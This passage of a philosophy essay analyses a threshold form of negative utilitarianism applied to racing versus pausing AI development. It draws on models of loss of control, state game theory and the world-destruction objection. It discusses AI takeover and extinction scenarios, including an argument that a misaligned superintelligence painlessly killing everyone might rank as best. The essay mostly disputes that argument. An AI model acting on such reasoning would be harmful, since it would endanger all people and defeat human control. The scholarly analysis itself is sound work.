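In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that fates worse than death "are hardly arcane" because they occur every day. The reader added that the medicine Bostrom hopes for would make far worse ones possible, because a treatment that could keep a patient alive for 1,400 years could also keep a torturer's victim alive that long.

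Adding a chance of prolonged torment to Bostrom's simplest model changes its result. Suppose that a launch couldn't cause extinction but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of putting everyone in torment for 1,400 years. Launching would then be better than never launching only if a year of torment were less than about 970 times as bad as a good year is good. Someone who holds the threshold view would instead compare the expected torment from launching with the torment people will experience anyway. If each person can expect six days of torment without superintelligence and none after a successful launch, the chance of the 1,400 years has to be below about 1 in 85,000 for launching to be better.

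Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or miserable have less to lose from it and more to gain, and some won't live to see a later one. The same is true of people in torment now, whom the threshold view puts first. But that view gives equal priority to people whom a failed launch would put in torment, and Bostrom's calculation includes no such people. In the discussion, he told critics that he wouldn't defend caring only about existing people as the correct view, though it might be part of one. Caring only about existing people leaves out most victims of any dictatorship that lasted for millions of years.

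### Danger that builds up during a pause

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger that grows with waiting against the one-time danger of deploying superintelligence. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

The economist Li Gan applies the distinction to the last stage of AI development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world state hazard, and the danger of building a more capable one step hazard. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues every month. Safety research reduces both. Gan writes the danger per month as

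(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard before any safety research, k is the step hazard per unit of progress, and S is the amount of safety knowledge. If these monthly dangers add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's scenario, this last stage takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control over AI, which corresponds to an H of 1.386. A 12-month pause at the start contributes 0.018 to H, because the first models are not very dangerous. Safety research during the pause reduces H for the period after it to 0.493. The total is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of losing control.

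The drop to 40 percent, however, is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match it, and nobody has measured that productivity. If productivity were half as high and the risk at full speed were still 75 percent, the same pause would leave a risk of about 57 percent.

A pause just before the end would be much more dangerous. By then state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause would carry a risk of more than 40 percent. Bostrom recommends pausing late because he expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. His advice differs from Gan's mainly because Bostrom's system becomes dangerous only at launch, while Gan's can escape control as soon as it exists. A late pause therefore makes sense only if developers can keep the finished system contained.

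Neither paper estimates torment, but Gan's numbers help to show what a supporter of the threshold view would need to know. If c is the chance of losing control, and Tₐ and Tₕ are the expected amounts of torment in AI-controlled and human-controlled futures, then the total is

c × Tₐ + (1 − c) × Tₕ.

A pause that reduces c from 75 to 40 percent changes this total by −0.35 × (Tₐ − Tₕ). It reduces torment if AI-controlled futures contain more of it, and increases torment if human-controlled ones do, which Tomasik thought nearly as likely. If a million people are in torment now and a one-year pause prolongs this by a year, Tₐ has to exceed Tₕ by about 2.9 million person-years to offset the added torment. A difference of only about 3 in a million in the chance of the torment future would be enough. So which kind of future contains more torment matters much more than how much suffering the pause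 prolongs.

A pause could also change Tₕ. If existing AI gave some government a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of setting up a permanent regime of torture, a ten-year pause would add a chance of about 1 in 10,000. That amounts to 10⁸ expected person-years, ten times the present suffering that the pause would prolong. Superintelligence might have prevented such a regime or made one more likely.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Countries might build a system of control to enforce it and drift toward totalitarian rule. An exemption for national security might move AI development into the military, making a coup easier. Developers might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. Chips and methods could improve during the pause, making later progress sudden and harder to control. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use up its own head start,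 because this requires no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. These are also reasons for a supporter of the threshold view to prefer such a pause to a worldwide ban, unless the ban would make torment much less likely in other ways.

### When states would choose to pause

Governments or companies would have to choose a pause. Many advocates of racing think that states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this position with payoffs of 3 each if neither side races and 2 each if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

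They reject this picture, partly because it understates the risks of racing. Besides a takeover by misaligned AI, they list people using obedient AI to dominate the world, war to stop a rival from getting ahead, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. They count a risk as catastrophic if it threatens at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, so torment can qualify, but only as one form of catastrophe among others.

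On the threshold view, these risks differ greatly in importance. A war that killed 100 million people after a week of agony each would cause about 1.9 million person-years of torment, which is as bad as a chance of about 1 in 500,000 of the torment future. Lasting domination by cruel rulers could therefore matter more than war even if it were thousands of times less likely. The evidence that racing raises the overall risk of catastrophe does not show whether it raises the risk of torment.

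*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models racing and pausing as a game between two states. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of AI. A state that pauses is slower but may still win, and its AI is always safe. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner gains at the loser's expense. Losing control is worth −C to both states, where C can be larger than 1.

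Suppose that the two states are equally advanced, that a loser gets nothing, and that even small differences in ability have a large effect on who wins. Their formulas then lead to three cases:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other does, but to race if the other races. They need to trust each other.
- If C is above 8.9, both states pause, whatever they expect of the other.

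If ability matters less to who wins, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races in the hope of overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium could therefore be in a state's own interest, and that rising concern about AI among researchers, governments and the public makes this more likely. They acknowledge that they treat states as single decision-makers in their model and assume the race ends when one wins.

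The third case does not necessarily fit supporters of the threshold view, even though they hold that no finite value of winning can make up for torment. In the model, nothing is worse than losing control, but losing control could mean painless extinction, while losing to a rival could mean torture. The model's formulas can still be used with expected torment in place of the payoffs. If a state's own victory would cause no torment, joining a rival's pause reduces expected torment only if lost control would cause at least 2.6 times as much of it as the rival's victory. Pausing while the rival races reduces it only if lost control would cause at least 9.9 times as much.

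If both governments held the threshold view and each expected the other to become a tyrant, they might both race. Each would also be assuming that its own victory would cause no torment, an assumption with little historical support. The adapted model also still assumes that pausing is perfectly safe, while in Gan's model the danger continues throughout a pause.

### Advice when the probabilities are uncertain by a factor of ten

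Estimates of the chance of losing control differ by more than a factor of ten. Besides the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25 percent chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of an AI catastrophe were 5 to 10 percent. Part of the gap exists because the estimates cover different events and periods. Estimates of torment are based on even less evidence.

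If each chance of torment in the original table could be ten times too high or too low, expected torment lies between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ person-years for racing and between 2 × 10⁸ and 2 × 10¹⁰ for pausing, so the ranges overlap almost completely. Some errors would change both numbers by the same factor. If software can't suffer, for example, both might be a hundred times too high, but racing would still have half the expected torment. Supporters therefore need to know the ratio between the two numbers more than their size. But the ratio depends on how human-controlled and AI-controlled futures compare, and if it is off by more than a factor of two in pausing's favor, pausing has less expected torment.

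Such errors can affect classical utilitarians too. If both chances of torment in the original table are ten times higher and torment is worth −100, racing is worth −0.30 and pausing −1.10, so they should race. If torment is worth −10, they should still pause, because the lower risk of extinction outweighs the higher risk of torment.

A supporter of the threshold view who thinks that racing has a 51 percent chance of causing less torment, and that the possible differences are the same size in both directions, should race. This advice is definite, but the next argument they read might change their estimate and reverse it. They could instead accept a range of probabilities and call one course better only if it has less expected torment under every probability in the range. Racing and pausing would then be incomparable, and either would be permissible. Letting flourishing decide such cases would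 favor pausing in the table, but it would also let happiness affect choices that might lead to more torment, which lexical priority is meant to prevent.

The view gives clearer advice about measures that reduce torment on either course. Suppose that banning the deliberate creation of suffering minds and protecting against AI systems that threaten torture would together cut the chance of the torment future by a tenth. In the original table, this would prevent 10⁸ expected person-years of torment with racing and 2 × 10⁸ with pausing. If both chances in the table were ten times too high, the measures would still prevent 10⁷ and 2 × 10⁷. Supporters of the view can recommend such measures without knowing which course is better, as long as the measures don't increase torment by making racing or pausing more likely.

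They can't compare pausing with racing, but they can compare different kinds of pause. A pause that limited governments' use of existing AI for surveillance and coercion would probably lead to less torment than an equally long one that didn't. A short pause could also be worthwhile if it let researchers find out whether a system was likely to make threats or pursue cruel goals. With a million people in torment now, a six-week pause would be worthwhile if the results lowered the chance of the torment future by more than 1 in 9 million. But a pause might not end on time. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become permanent, and the present suffering it prolonged would then keep growing.

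## A painless extinction

The comparison of racing and pausing assigned zero torment to both painless extinction and a flourishing future. Racing ranked higher on the threshold view partly because it left fewer surviving worlds in which torment could occur. Critics of negative utilitarianism have argued for about seventy years that a theory with consequences like this must be wrong.

### The ruler and the weapon

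In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it, the people now alive will certainly suffer somewhat before they die of other causes. Using it would reduce suffering, so a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would have a duty to kill everyone. Smart thought killing everyone would be plainly wicked.

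Alongside the reduction of suffering, Popper proposed two other principles, which Smart shortens to "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". A ruler who blows up the world seems to violate both. Smart answers that we oppose even well-meaning tyrants because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and there would be no long run if the world were destroyed. If Popper insisted on the two principles anyway, they would conflict with the duty to reduce suffering, and Smart thinks anyone who took that duty seriously would have to override them.

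Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection back three more years, to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius. Hedenius raised it against his own theory, which held that goods cannot make up for some evils. That theory was closer to the threshold view than the one Smart criticized, which counted only suffering.

If the worst pain anyone could ever feel were a toothache, the threshold view would give the ruler no reason to use the weapon, because a happy world would rank above an empty one. But an empty world ranks above any world with even a one-in-a-billion chance of a year of torment, just as the dull world ranked above the flourishing one, and more happiness can't change this. Every real future carries a far greater chance of torment, so the threshold view ranks an empty world above all of them. Accepting a range of thresholds instead of one leads to the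 same result, because some real suffering counts as torment on every threshold in any reasonable range.

Smart applies the same reasoning to single murders. Painless killing would benefit the victim, the grief of relatives would be irrational, and the state could keep order by issuing licenses. This is less of a problem for the threshold view, because killing one person can harm survivors, while the ruler's weapon leaves no survivors. If someone has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a year in torment, killing them painlessly prevents an expected thousandth of a person-year of torment. The killing makes things worse if it raises the chance of such a year for a bereaved parent, or for neighbors afraid of the licensing office, by more than that in total.

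In a defense of negative utilitarianism, BLTC Research replies that people who think no suffering could justify ending the world would never be willing to test this on themselves, and that thousands of people with more experience of suffering disagree every year. People who kill themselves to escape pain show that death can be better than their own lives, but not that everyone else should die too.

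### Killing and replacing everyone

Smart noted that ordinary utilitarians can condemn the ruler because the weapon would destroy so much happiness. Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism has the same kind of problem. Dale Jamieson pointed out in 1984 that a classical utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people take their place. If the replacements would be even slightly happier, the killing becomes a duty. Knutsson says philosophers have barely discussed this since, though they still cite Smart.

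Knutsson compares classical utilitarianism with the form of negative utilitarianism that counts only suffering. The verdicts of the threshold view follow from the pair (T, W). In each case, the question is whether to spare everyone or kill them painlessly:

| Case | Only suffering counts | Threshold view | Classical utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world as it is, with nothing afterwards | Kill | Kill | Kill only if the future would be bad on balance |
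| A paradise with a few pinpricks, with nothing afterwards | Kill | Spare | Spare |
| A paradise without suffering, with slightly happier replacements | Either | Kill | Kill |
| A world whose replacements have more torment, but more happiness minus suffering | Spare | Spare | Kill |

The last case is the worst for classical utilitarians. Suppose the present population would have 100 units of happiness and 40 of torment in its future, while its replacements would have 300 of happiness and 230 of torment. Replacement raises the net total from 60 to 70, so a classical utilitarian has to kill everyone and bring about almost six times as much torment. Knutsson argues that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder a bystander. That justification doesn't apply to killing people to make room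 for happier beings.

The threshold view gives the right answer in this case, but it requires killing the inhabitants of the perfect paradise, because T is zero either way and W breaks the tie. So it has both problems, while a theory that counts only suffering has only Smart's problem. The paradise problem would hardly ever arise in practice, since expected torment is almost never equal for both options.

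Some classical utilitarians, such as the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, hope that wiser and happier beings will one day replace us. Tännsjö imagines a night sky in which every star is a blissful robot. He may be thinking of a slow and peaceful change, but a classical utilitarian who wants this future has to explain why a superintelligence shouldn't bring it about sooner by killing us painlessly.

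Knutsson considers the reply that classical utilitarianism requires killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. He finds this too vague unless someone says how to count possible situations, and he thinks the two theories are about equally likely to require killing everyone in real life. In a draft appendix that he cut from the published article, he discusses whether our intuitions are more reliable in one kind of case than in the other. He considers the claim that we can't trust our reactions to the replacement cases because nobody can picture how blissful the replacements would be. He doesn't find this plausible, and adds that a negative utilitarian could equally say that nobody can picture all the suffering in a future without the weapon.

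His argument works against classical utilitarians who reject negative utilitarianism because of Smart's ruler, but not against people who believe that killing the innocent is wrong whatever the consequences, since they can reject both theories.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres asks what would be bad about a superintelligence that killed everyone. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as philosophers distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or ended lives early against people's will. The disagreement is about what to add to this:

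- Equivalence views add nothing. Extinction is as bad as the suffering and deaths that lead to it. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications.
- Further-loss views add the loss of everything that would have come later, such as happiness, art, science and the memory of the dead. Some who hold them expect at least 10⁵⁸ future digital people, and think that losing those lives would be far worse than eight billion painful deaths.
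- Pro-extinctionist views say that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most of their supporters still condemn killing. David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if people stop having children voluntarily.

Torres describes several ways a superintelligence could end humanity. It might use physics we can't understand to kill everyone within a week, or find a method that works instantly and without warning. It might also persuade everyone, with good arguments, to stop having children, in which case our species would die out in about 120 years. The threshold verdicts in the table are based on the assumption that no being capable of suffering survives or replaces us.

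| View | A week of painful deaths | Instant death without warning | Voluntary childlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible | Bad if death harms the person who dies | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Terrible, mainly because of the lost future | Terrible | Terrible |
| Most pro-extinctionists | Terrible at first, then an improvement | Wrong, then an improvement | Good |
| Threshold view | Better than survival if the week causes less torment than the future would | Better than survival | Better than survival if the last generations suffer less torment than a surviving humanity would |

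The threshold view agrees with pro-extinctionists about being extinct, but condemns less of what leads up to it. Benatar thinks killing people is wrong even if they feel nothing. But on the threshold view, eight billion instant deaths add nothing to T, and the victims' lost happy years count only as a tiebreaker.

Many further-loss theorists use "humanity" in a way that could include our successors. Nick Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a superintelligence that killed every human being might count as humanity. Two people who both say they want to prevent human extinction may therefore want very different things. On the threshold view, whatever we call the successors, they matter first of all because they might be in torment or cause it.

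### An AI that kills everyone

If a misaligned superintelligence were certain to kill all sentient life painlessly and to create nothing that could suffer, the threshold view would rank this above any realistic alternative. Someone who holds the view might therefore conclude that racing is good because it makes a misaligned superintelligence more likely. This argument works only if all of these conditions hold, or are at least likely enough.

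The first condition is that people die without torment. In Torres's scenario, everyone dies within a week. If all eight billion people were in torment the whole time, this would add about 150 million person-years of torment. Torres thinks going extinct could cause more suffering than other disasters, because people in ordinary disasters can tell each other that it isn't the end of the world. Even slow, voluntary extinction could be hard on those who live through it. Benatar thinks the last generation's lives might be so miserable that having some children to make the decline more gradual would be justifiable.

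This reply is weaker than it sounds. If a million people are in torment at any moment, as in the calculation about delayed cures, humanity accumulates 150 million person-years of torment in 150 years. Unless people nearly abolish torment soon, a long human future will contain more of it than even the most horrible week could.

Animals are a larger problem for the argument. If only humans died, wild animals would have more room, and nobody would be left who might one day help them. Factory farming would end, which supports the argument. Knutsson reports that two specialists rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They roughly agreed about caged hens (−8 and −7) but disagreed about chickens raised for meat (3 and −8), so even the lives of the animals we know best are hard to judge. An AI system that covered the Earth with machinery might kill the animals too, but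 one that had no use for the oceans or forests might leave the animals there alone.

Suffering could also return after every sentient being on Earth had died. Life could evolve again and might produce another civilization that spread into space. Alien civilizations might settle regions that humans would otherwise have reached, and cause either more or less suffering there than humans would have. Knutsson also mentions considerations in favor of extinction, such as that a dead Earth can't spread suffering to other planets, and that a new civilization might not have time to develop before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Bergman concludes that ending all sentience for good is practically impossible. He admits that this belief is suspiciously convenient for him, but he thinks it is true.

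The main reason to doubt the argument is that the AI system might cause suffering after humans are extinct. Knutsson thinks a general AI is one of the most feasible causes of human extinction, but also the one most likely to replace us with vast numbers of new sentient beings. A system that kills people for resources would probably use those resources, and it might create minds that suffer as it expands.

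The worked comparison of racing and pausing shows how much depends on this. It assumed that nothing capable of suffering replaced us after extinction, which had a chance of 29.9 percent with racing and 9.8 percent with pausing. Let e be the average torment in an extinction future. Expected torment is then

- Racing: 10⁹ + 0.299e
- Pausing: 2 × 10⁹ + 0.098e

The two are equal when e is about 5 billion person-years. The torment future contained 10¹² person-years of torment, so the threshold view favors pausing if an AI system that has killed everyone has more than a 1-in-200 chance of then causing that much. Nobody knows whether the chance is above or below 1 in 200. A supporter of the view who wants to race would have to be confident that it is below, even though, by assumption, the system's makers neither understood nor controlled it.

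### Bergman's replies

These doubts concern real AI systems, but the weapon in Smart's example works perfectly, and we can stipulate that nothing will ever live again. Anyone who answers the objection in principle has to explain why the ruler still shouldn't use the weapon.

Bergman first responds that other theories can also imply that we should destroy the world. If the only options were torturing a thousand people forever, with no happiness for anyone, and painlessly ending all sentience, almost everyone would choose to end sentience. This shows that an empty world can be the better outcome. But the objection is that, on the threshold view, an empty world is better than even a wonderful one with a slight chance of torment, and the example doesn't make that any easier to believe.

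He also appeals to moral uncertainty, since he isn't completely confident in his view and may have missed some absolute moral constraints. This appeal can backfire. On some ways of comparing theories, even a 1 percent credence in the threshold view outweighs every finite good, so a ruler who merely suspected that the view was right would have to use the weapon. If the ruler also gave some credence to an absolute ban on killing, there would be infinitely strong reasons on both sides. Uncertainty restrains the ruler more reliably under methods that limit the influence of unlikely theories, such as giving each theory votes in proportion to its probability. Even then, it affects only what an uncertain person should do, and the threshold view itself still requires using the weapon.

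Another reply is that people with different values do better by cooperating. Supporters of the threshold view want safeguards against torture and rules for digital minds, and they can only get them with the help of people who want humanity to survive. Anyone who hoped for extinction would lose these allies. This is a good practical reason to support measures that reduce the risks of both extinction and extreme suffering. But it gives Smart's ruler no reason to hold back, because the benefits of cooperation come later and the weapon would end humanity before then.

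Knutsson describes an argument that might extend cooperation to the ruler. It assumes the universe is so large that many beings elsewhere face similar choices and reason as the ruler does. If the ruler destroys everyone, that is evidence that these beings will also do things others find abhorrent, including things the ruler would abhor, while restraint would be evidence that they will show restraint too. The argument depends on a disputed decision theory, on which people should consider what their choices indicate as well as what they cause. Knutsson thinks the argument supports classical and negative utilitarians equally well.

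Bergman adds that nobody should take an irreversible step without broad agreement among thoughtful people, because whoever takes it might be wrong. On his own view, waiting is bad because it prolongs present torment. But as with a ten-year pause, even a small chance of discovering in time that the plan would lead to the torment future could justify the delay. A ruler who was certain of the result, though, would have nothing to learn by waiting, and the threshold view gives no independent weight to other people's agreement. If Bergman wants consensus to matter even then, he needs a constraint that his theory of value doesn't contain.

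The unilateralist's curse is a related reason for caution. If several people can each take an irreversible step alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Suppose the step is a mistake, and each of ten people independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it's a good idea. The chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. This applies to the AI race because the developer most confident that its system is safe is likely to launch first. The curse counts against racing whether that developer hopes for a utopia or an empty world. It doesn't apply to Smart's ruler, because no one else has the weapon.

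Bergman accepts that his view has strange implications in principle. He imagines someone who could destroy the universe by triggering vacuum collapse, a hypothetical physical process, and who is quite sure that this would reduce torment overall. At least on a naive reading of his theory, this person should do it. He prefers to look for the correct theory first and then add safeguards for using it, instead of assuming that a correct theory can't have such implications. His safeguards are sensible advice for fallible people who have to live with others, but they don't make the empty world rank any lower in his theory.

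Knutsson reaches a similar verdict on another common defense, that people who try to maximize good consequences should develop good characters and follow ordinary moral rules instead of calculating. He argues that a person with the best character might never kill everyone, but killing everyone could still be the right act. He adds that it might be best for at least a few people, such as presidents or dictators, to be prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances.

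### Constraints against killing

Supporters of the threshold view can avoid the duty to kill by denying that people must always bring about the best outcome. *Varieties of minimalist moral views* (Ajantaival, 2023) describes several theories without this requirement for people who think that only reducing bad things makes the world better. A theory of rights could forbid killing innocent people. A theory of virtue could require people to act as a kind and honest person would, which rules out murdering humanity. A social contract theory could require people to follow the rules they would agree to live under, and few would agree to a rule that let anyone with a powerful enough weapon kill them.

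These theories answer Smart in principle, because the ruler must not use the weapon even if it's certain to work. But the empty world is still the better outcome, so someone who accepts a constraint against killing may still hope that an asteroid will hit the Earth. The same person could watch others race toward a deadly AI system without killing anyone. The constraint would stop them from building the system themselves, but only a duty to protect others would require them to vote for a pause. Knutsson holds a similar view. He calls an empty world the best possible world, but he thinks people should behave well and make the existing world less awful.

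Another response changes the ranking by counting killing, or premature death, as an evil apart from any suffering it causes. Ajantaival mentions both options. Suppose a supporter gives killings the same priority as torment. Using the weapon would add eight billion killings. But Torres reports that about 440,000 people are murdered every year, and at that rate murders would pass eight billion after about 18,000 years. If humanity lasts longer than that and the murder rate stays the same, the ruler could reduce the total number of killings by killing everyone now. Treating murder as something to minimize therefore protects people much less than forbidding it.

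In *Exit Duty Generator*, Matti Häyry (2023) replaces the reduction of suffering with the reduction of frustrated needs, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. According to *Exit Duty Generator by Matti Häyry*, an online discussion of the article, these are the needs not to suffer and not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed". If meeting some people's needs would frustrate those of others, Häyry leaves the verdict to a fuller ethical analysis. The ruler's weapon creates such a conflict because it spares future victims by overriding the autonomy of everyone now alive. The theory therefore doesn't require the ruler to use the weapon, but whether it forbids this depends on the fuller analysis.

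Ajantaival also describes rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if generally adopted. A rule that allowed killing to reduce suffering would probably cause fear and conflict, and conflict between powerful groups is one of the most likely sources of large-scale torment. This is a strong argument against letting governments or companies act on such a rule. It's weaker against a rule that forbids killing except with a weapon certain to kill everyone painlessly, because nobody would remain to fear its next use. Here again, the defense depends on the fact that no real person can be certain a weapon would do this.

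Anyone who adds a constraint against killing also has to decide how strong it is. If it always takes priority over torment, a government may not kill one innocent bystander to stop a regime that would torture millions. If torment always takes priority, the ruler still has to use the weapon. A constraint of intermediate strength might allow killing someone only if this prevents at least 1,000 person-years of torment. Killing eight billion people would then have to prevent 8 trillion person-years. The ten-million-year dictatorship in the worked comparison contains only one trillion, so the constraint would forbid the weapon, but a future with a thousand times as much torment would justify it.

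Such a constraint could also change the verdict on racing. In the comparison, racing raises the chance that AI kills everyone by about 20 percentage points, or 1.6 billion expected deaths, and prevents a billion expected person-years of torment. That is less than one person-year for each death, far below the 1,000 that the constraint requires. A supporter who applied the constraint to risks as well as certain killings would have to favor pausing, whether the chance of torment after a pause is 0.1 or 0.2 percent.
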